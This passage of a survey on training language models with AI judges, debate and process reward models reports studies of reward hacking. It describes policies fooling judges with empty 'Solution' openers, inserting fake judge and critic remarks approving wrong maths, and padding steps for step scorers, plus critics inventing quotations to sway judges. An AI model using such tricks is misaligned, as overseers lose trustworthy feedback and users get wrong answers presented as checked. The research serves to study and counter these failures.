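| Rubric score and bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training with the self-praise bonus left the model worse than no further training. The damage did not show up on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 and the one trained on the rubric alone scored 8.5. Arena-Hard also uses a language model as its grader, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the learned style happened to suit it. Their experiment shows how a policy responds to a known bias, but does not measure how large the biases of ordinary judges are.

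Judges can fail even at a narrow task. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a response, and only had to check whether the response matched the reference. During one training run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained openers such as "Solution" with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

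The researchers then gave ten such empty responses to several judges on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Yet on ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 versus 0.90 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement). As in the earlier worked example, testing on ordinary answers would not have revealed the weakness.

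Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Hiding the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positives on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. The most effective fix was to fine-tune a judge on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses, but the test used a fixed list of them, and a policy in training can find new responses that fool the judge.

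### Do written criteria reduce the reward for charm?

A judge with a list of criteria has less freedom to reward an answer for being pleasant. This could matter a lot for AI judges, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models chose flattering answers far more often than people did.

There is good evidence that judges follow written criteria. The panel of three models reversed its preference when it received a rubric, so a rubric can override a judge's general impression. But in that case the panel took more account of errors, padding and irrelevance when it judged by general impression, because the rubric left out much of what made an answer good.

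The policies trained on rubrics mostly learned to look thorough by covering more topics and adding more of the content that the criteria listed. Written criteria may well have reduced the reward for charm, but they created a reward for apparent completeness, which can mislead a reader just as effectively. Criteria also can't remove a preference that the judge applies without instruction. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* shows this with empty responses that judges accepted.

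A direct test of the argument would train two policies with the same judge, one with a rubric and one without, and compare how much each flattered users and how often each was right. None of these experiments did this. For now, the case for specific criteria is strongest where each criterion names something that a judge can find in the text and that a policy can't easily fake.

### Qualities that depend on how people respond

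Some questions, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder, may have nothing to verify beyond people's responses. If readers who understand two poems and have had time to think still prefer one, it is hard to say what later event could prove them wrong. In the notation of the first section, R* is then itself a human response, so an impression is the right target.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can serve as an extension of the designers' judgement, as evidence about some fact, or as an authority whose view helps settle the question. Readers plausibly have authority over whether a poem moves them, but their opinion about a drug dose is only evidence, and weaker evidence than a pharmacist's reference book.

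The argument supports using people's considered responses, which are harder to collect than quick choices. RLHF Book points out that preferences change during and after labelling and depend on how a question is framed. People also have preferences about their preferences, so someone may enjoy flattery and wish they didn't. An AI judge adds another step, because its rating of a tone matters only as far as it predicts what people would think.

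Bai and colleagues' overtrained models produced stock phrases such as "You are valid, valued, and cared for," which may comfort someone who reads it once but will probably seem hollow to a person who sees it in every reply. A judge that reads one conversation at a time can't detect this, even if it predicts a first-time reader's reaction perfectly. Kindness also has consequences beyond the user's immediate reaction. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew felt supportive to many users but encouraged some of them to act on impulse.

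Honesty needs different treatment because many statements are true or false regardless of how anyone feels about them. A program or a person with the right source can check whether an app exists or whether a quotation appears in a passage. A judge that reads only the answer may reward its frank tone and careful hedging but miss a false statement. Developers could therefore verify factual claims and leave tone to people's considered judgement. Verifying individual statements would still miss some misleading answers, since an answer can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true.

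## Debate: an opponent argues before the judge decides

An answer can mislead by what it leaves out, and a judge who reads only the answer may never learn what is missing. Debate adds a second model, which is rewarded for persuading the judge that the first one is wrong. The reward still depends on the judge's impression, but the judge now has more information.

### The game and its central claim

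In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game for training models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

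"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of weighing every fact about both places. The argument is informative because each debater wants to make the strongest point available.

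The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honest answers win more often and training makes them more common. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings.

They also offer an analogy from the theory of computation. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$, with $H = 1$ if the judge accepts. A policy trained against a lone judge has to solve the problem on the left, and a debater the problem on the right:

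$$\exists x\; H(q,x) = 1 \qquad\qquad \exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots) = 1$$

Any text $x$ that the judge accepts satisfies the left-hand formula, even a convincing wrong answer. In the right-hand formula, the opening answer $x_0$ must hold up against every possible reply $x_1$. If the judge is a fast algorithm, the left-hand formula covers the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found (the class NP). With enough rounds, the right-hand formula covers every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (the class PSPACE), which computer scientists believe is a far larger class than NP.

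Counting primes shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,030 primes up to $2^{20}$ (about a million), when there are really 82,025. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 82,030, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test directly.

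Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel contained. In both examples, therefore, the judge bases its decision on something the debaters can't fake.

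### Arguments that nobody can check

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can always tell which half contains the error. The theory ensures this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models don't, and a dishonest debater can exploit that. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a debater can break an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for either side to check. This *obfuscated arguments problem* had already arisen on its own in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

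Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. One step is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob may know the conclusion is false, but he has to challenge a particular step. If he guesses, he picks a correct step 99 times out of 100 and loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task in *prover-estimator debate*. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob only estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't point to an estimate that is clearly wrong. But an argument of 100 such steps contains one false step on average, so it doesn't establish its conclusion, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

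They prove that an honest Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice on average, without using much more computing power than she does. But Bob's estimates could also defeat a true argument with the same structure. Alice can count on winning with a true answer only if she has a *stable* argument for it, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. A programmer, for example, would need to offer many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them have little effect on the conclusion. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers because a model could not find a stable argument for them.

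A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the first version of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou have since built the first complete version of the protocol with trained language models. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still found problems with the incentives.

### How judges respond to debates

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF. In that version, the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, because the consultant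 may have to defend an answer it would never have proposed.

Early results were mixed. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the passage under discussion, while Zachary Kenton and others found weaker and less consistent benefits when nothing was hidden from the judge. Some of the benefit Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text rather than helping judges weigh arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success in making judges more accurate by training the debaters, after an earlier attempt had failed.

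*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the central claim on people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a second group, which had a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the groups started at different levels, the final figures are the safer comparison, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

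AI judges improved less consistently. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far rhetoric can move a human judge. They generated debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. Across 369 participants, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect. But training a model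 to win debates would similarly select for speeches that sway the judge.

Some evidence for the claim also comes from questions without a correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) first measured which side models favoured on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. An AI judge found the models more persuasive when they defended that side. But when the models could choose a side and had a description of the judge, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to agree with.

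So true positions may have an advantage, but it appears modest, and style can shift verdicts by a similar amount. Training a model on judges' verdicts could amplify either effect. None of these studies did that, so they can't show which effect would end up larger.

### One model trained in three ways

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran that experiment at Google DeepMind. They chose competition-style maths problems so that they could use an answer key to measure how far the judge's verdicts had drifted from the correct answers. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one.

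They trained the same starting model in three ways:

- With the judge alone, the policy plays Alice and writes a solution. The judge reads it and decides whether the final answer is right.
- With a critic, the policy also plays Bob, who reads Alice's solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both before deciding.
- With an answer check, a program compares Alice's final answer with the key, as in RLVR.

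The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice meant 0.75 for her and 0.25 for him. Both runs with the judge used the answer key only to measure the results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer check | 77.3% |

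The answer check serves as an approximate upper limit. Kenton and colleagues express the benefit of the critic as the share of the gap that it closed:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%$$

This figure is approximate. It pools three judge-only runs and four debate runs but includes only one run with the answer check, and a 2.1-point difference is small.

The runs differed more after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its highest point. Comparing peaks therefore makes the judge-only method look better than it would be in practice. A developer could reach its 72.6% peak only by stopping training at the right moment, and finding that moment requires an answer key, which would make the judge unnecessary.

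### What the policy learned from the judge alone

Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts agreed with the answer key by using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, $a$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $p$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

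In another invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.70 and the MCC is 0.52. If the judge later accepts 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.93 but the MCC falls to 0.25. Someone without an answer key couldn't calculate the MCC, so the rising reward would look like progress.

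In the judge-only runs, agreement with the key fell steadily as the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Reward rose while accuracy eventually fell, so these runs optimized for appearance.

The policy came to rely on an authoritative tone and unjustified shortcuts, and it sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Most strikingly, it wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. In one example from late in training, it miscounted the possible orders in which a secretary could type some letters, then added a long series of remarks in which both characters found the reasoning sound. The real judge accepted the answer. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%.

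The judge's assessments also got worse, although nobody had retrained the judge. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated Alice's steps, because the policy had learned to write solutions that made the judge check less.

These tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data, the policy trained with the answer check earned much less reward on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was much smaller for the policy trained with the judge alone. They suggest that a judge makes the same mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment is consistent with this, since wrong answers spread mainly when the check accepted the same wrong answer on every problem.

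### What changed when a critic replied

With a critic, the judge's agreement with the answer key stayed stable for much longer. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not develop the other habits from the judge-only runs. Unjustified steps became riskier because the critic could point them out.

Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because he earned a reward only when Alice lost. A second prompt told him to present the strongest case against Alice and produced the same behaviour. In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose. Her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to a similar peak, since solving the problems was an easier way to win. Prompt instructions had little lasting influence when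 the reward favoured something else.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the judge alone, reward hacking set in faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice rebut the critique helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. A judge that can solve a problem unaided needs the debate less, and a rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

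Other changes to the game did worse. One was to show the judge two solutions and ask which was better, in the hope that a correct solution would help it spot an incorrect one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than the judge of single solutions, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. RLHF usually relies on such comparisons, so it may have the same problem, although this test was preliminary and used an AI judge. Asking Alice to divide her solution into short numbered steps also led to a lower peak and a faster decline. A critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

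Debate training was also slower. Only half of each batch improved Alice's solutions, and training the two roles stably required a learning rate four times lower.

### The critic exploits the judge too

Bob is also a policy trained on the judge's impressions, so he has the same incentive as Alice to seem right even when he is wrong. In preliminary runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about the same experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that accuracy then collapsed.

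Kenton and colleagues contained this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing Bob's reward for longer ones. Bob could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict the critic.

Even within the limit, Bob sometimes quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, though he also pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped. He easily swayed the weakened judge, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and using capital letters for emphasis.

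Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this matters less than it seems to. Developers discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so his job is to attack that answer as hard as possible, and he may lie to do it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that his tricks do not inspire confidence. The limits developers need to contain these tricks may also stop Bob from making some substantive criticisms, so the judge could miss subtle flaws in Alice's solutions.

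The earlier arithmetic of selection helps explain how Alice could still improve, since she gains by being right as long as $t$ is greater than $f$. Alice's tricks raise $f$, so wrong answers are rewarded more often. Bob's bluster can lower both $t$ and $f$. If it cuts $t$ from 0.9 to 0.5 and $f$ from 0.3 to 0.1, the judge rejects far more right answers, but Alice still gains by being right. But if Bob wins almost every time, $t$ and $f$ both approach zero, and Alice can no longer learn anything about her work from the reward.

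Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on maths with a weaker AI judge. In that experiment, the solutions became more accurate, but exploitation of the judge increased during training instead of falling. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they contained errors, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

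The two experiments differ in several ways, but Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report, so it may earn more reward by raising spurious objections. Speaking order is another possible cause. The critic spoke last in Wells and colleagues' games, and Carro and colleagues, in their 2025 experiments on moral dilemmas, found a significant bias in favour of whichever debater spoke second. But the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so speaking order can't explain the difference between the two results by itself.

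Another test bears directly on the claim that lies are easier to refute than to sustain. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify her solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A debater that can tell whether a solution is correct can still struggle to persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts are too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

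### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They did not train any models. In their setup, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees, so neither has to defend a position it would reject. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer argues for its own solution. The judge sees the whole problem, and a program checks whether the solution is correct.

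The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems or visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each pair, a stronger model played the debaters and a weaker one played the judge. They measured the judge with macro-F1, which weighs performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked something out for itself.

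| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge verified, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

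Debate helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The size of the gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, since a simpler one cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Reducing false positives is more valuable in training than reducing wrongful rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. On the programming task, the judge still did worse with a second consultant in place of the critic than with debate, so the benefit came from having an independent critic and not just from more text.

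Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a useful critic. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the same two pairs, the judge verified less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the disagreement as if it were testimony. The experiment had only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it can't show how much each one matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added a maths task in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which describes a minimum level of capability the judge must reach.

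Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the rebuttals changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts in the pairs where debate helped, and did not measurably affect the judge's performance. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that rebuttals added nothing with their normal judge, but helped the weakened judge during training. A developer who only needs to label answers could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals.

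Debate can replace a judge's general impression with a small question that the judge can check. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a critic claims that a function in a large program returns the wrong value. The argument narrows to whether the company's servers run a particular version of a library, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program. This helps only if the judge checks the answer rather than simply believing the more forceful speaker.

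Debates about maths, code and logic can often end in a question that has an objective answer. Kenton and colleagues caution that where no such answer exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or plausible one. They suggest testing debate on these tasks by treating a more powerful model's judgments as the truth, which would again measure one judge's impressions against another's.

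## Process supervision: scoring the steps of a solution

Process supervision scores every step of a solution, so the policy can learn where its work went wrong as well as whether the result was right. The scores usually come from a model that reads the steps, which makes them impressions even when a program could check the final answer.

### What a final answer leaves out

Under GRPO, every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useful step, a detour or a mistake that happened not to matter. The method also learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers get the same reward. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the chance of this is

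$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, there is an 85% chance that all eight of its answers will be wrong. *VeriGate* reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 45.6% of prompts from a set of competition maths problems, and still earned none on 39.9% after one pass of training.

Long solutions make the problem worse. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models how much a final result reveals about an early step. Each later step preserves only a share $\eta$ of the evidence, so the evidence about step $t$ in a process of $H$ steps shrinks in proportion to $\eta^{H-t}$. In simplified form, $n$ samples are enough to assess only the last

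$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps, where $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the original signal. In one of Emadi's examples, a production line with $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 test items, this gives about 47 steps. Doubling the number of items adds only about four more. Sampling many answers to the same prompt helps little if they tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers, no number of them is worth more than five independent ones. An intermediate check restarts the decay, so Emadi concludes that sufficiently long processes need feedback along the way.

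### Collecting labels and training a scorer

Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a reference solution and had them mark the first major mistake in each solution they reviewed. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that contained wrong information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. To get the most from a limited budget, they collected labels only on problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

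A process reward model learns from such labels to estimate, after each step, the probability that everything so far is correct. Uesato and colleagues compared it with an outcome reward model, which also gives a score after each step but learns from labels that mark every step as correct if the final answer matches the key and incorrect otherwise. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step three but reaches the right answer by luck. The process labels mark the last three steps as incorrect, while the outcome labels mark all five as correct.

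Developers can use the scores in several ways. To choose among finished solutions, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 for each problem, added up the scores of those with the same final answer, and took the answer with the highest total. For training, they had the policy write 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. Developers can also have a model decline the problems with the lowest scores. Declining 30% of problems this way cut one model's error rate on the problems it answered from 14.1% to 2.7%.

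Scoring the steps of a solution requires a judge who understands the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a program can measure the area and power consumption of a finished layout, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

### The first direct comparison

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. They call the second measure trace error.

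Some of the models started from only five worked examples in the prompt. Others first learned to imitate thousands of human-written solutions, which is also a form of process supervision.

| Starting point | Further training | Choice among samples | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
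| Five examples | Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced right answers nearly as often as imitating human solutions did, and needed far less labelling, but it produced sound reasoning less often. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. The solution included the line "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct final answer, 12 masks in two days.

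Uesato and colleagues report that training directly on final answers gave a trace error of 12.4% at best, while their best process-based method gave 3.8%. But the model with 3.8% had also started from human solutions. Another model with the same start was trained on final answers, and its trace error was 3.7% when an outcome reward model chose among its samples. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the human solutions, and little from the step labels.

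The measurements are also noisy, since each trace error rate comes from 200 solutions. The two headline figures fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if only mistakes that both raters identified count, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if mistakes that either rater identified count.

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model learned to judge reasoning steps even though it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. This would explain why training against the outcome reward model cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% for models that started from five examples.

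This result is more likely in maths because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers there. Uesato and colleagues caution that it may not hold where bad behaviour improves the outcome, such as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer benefit from step labels on harder competition problems. Choosing among many sampled solutions, a reward model trained on step labels picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on outcomes. They also released about 800,000 human step labels. Their work helped make process reward models a standard tool, and some later ones, such as Math-Shepherd, used no human labels.

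### How a policy exploits a step scorer

A step scorer judges text, so a policy can learn to write steps that merely look sound. The scorer may also be least reliable on hard problems, where developers need it most. *VeriGate* found that one strong process reward model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on an easier set of problems but much less well on harder ones, where many correct solutions scored low.

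*VeriGate* tested replacing the answer check with step scores. The reward was the product of a solution's step scores. On problems that the policy had previously failed every time, this reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. No method made much progress on these hard problems, so this result alone is weak evidence against step scores. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model also did badly on ordinary benchmarks after training on step scores. It solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems and 14.2% of a set of competition problems, compared with 71.1% and 39.8% after training with an answer check. A 7-billion-parameter model lost much less, at most about three points on any of six benchmarks.

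Wrong solutions that scored highly tended to be longer than other wrong solutions, with more steps and more stock structural words. In one example, the policy worked through a geometry problem in tidy numbered steps that each looked plausible, but it made a basic error and got the wrong answer.

Emadi points out that adding up step scores rewards solutions that are mostly correct but still invalid. If a solution has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, it will contain 99 correct steps on average, but the chance that all 100 are right is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, but a single biased score can then distort the reward for the whole solution.

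### Letting the answer check decide

*VeriGate* proposes using the step scorer only when all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, since the answer check then gives the policy nothing to learn from. If some answers are right and others wrong, training uses the check alone. If all are right, no further training on the problem is needed.

When the step scorer is in use, each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps in the solution:

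$$c_j = \sum_{k \ge j} r_k$$

The method then compares each total with the average for the prompt, as GRPO does with whole answers. This cancels out a habit of style that raises every total by the same amount, but not one that appears in only some of the answers. For instance, a solution padded with extra plausible steps will have higher totals than a shorter one. *VeriGate* acknowledges that biases in the scorer can still affect training on these prompts.

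Adding the gate to the method that multiplied step scores brought the smaller model's GSM8K accuracy back from 31.2% to 71.0%. But the advertised gains of 20% and 12% make the benefit over an ordinary answer check look larger than it is, because they average the relative improvements on six benchmarks, including one where the larger model's score rose from 6.67% to 10%. In percentage points, average accuracy rose by about 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

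Scoring the policies with a second scorer, Math-Shepherd, gives some evidence about the quality of their reasoning. The policy trained only on step scores averaged 0.51 from its training scorer but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, while the *VeriGate* policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The first policy had evidently learned to write steps that its own training scorer rated highly. However, both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this test, so the *VeriGate* policy's higher score from Math-Shepherd did not correspond to more correct answers.

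### When accurate step scores teach the wrong strategy

Even if a scorer judges every step accurately, the step that looks best now may not lead to the best result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for avoiding this. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far. Let $A_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set of next actions that allow the best expected final result, and $A_{\text{step}}(h)$ the set that allows the highest expected total of step rewards. A policy that maximizes step rewards is certain to be best for the final result as well if and only if

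$$A_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq A_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h$$

The step rewards don't have to equal the final reward. They only have to rank the best actions correctly.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and can make two searches before it answers. Search A raises the chance to 70%, after which no other search helps. Search B reveals nothing useful by itself, but it allows a follow-up search that raises the chance to 95%. A scorer that rewards only immediate progress gives A 0.20 and B 0. Both scores measure immediate progress accurately, but they train the agent to choose A. If B also gets credit for the progress that follows it, it scores 0.45 and the agent learns to choose B.

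Wu and colleagues tested this on small models that used tools to identify a hidden target. The researchers knew the cost and reliability of every tool, so they could compute the best strategy exactly. Models trained on the final result came closest to that strategy, while models trained on immediate progress came closest to a greedy strategy of valuing each tool only for what it reveals next.

They then gradually increased the credit each action received for later progress, from none at 0 to full at 1. The learned policies switched from mostly greedy choices to mostly far-sighted ones between credit levels of 0.5 and 0.7. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the step rewards began to satisfy the condition in every test situation. A pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, given descriptions of the tools in ordinary language, showed the same contrast between final and immediate rewards.

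If developers have a final reward, they can add step rewards without changing the best strategy. They choose an estimate of how promising each situation is and reward each step by the change in that estimate. Over a whole attempt, the step rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, so if the last estimate is fixed, no choice of steps can increase their total. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained with rewards of this kind stayed close to the best strategy.

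The researchers wrote the formula that produced the immediate-progress scores, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a learned scorer also makes mistakes. *VeriGate*'s totals credit a step for what follows it, but they measure how sound the later steps look rather than how much closer those steps bring the solution to an answer. Judging progress requires predicting what comes later, as does approving an action in advance for its future usefulness.

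### Readable solutions and judges of whole proofs

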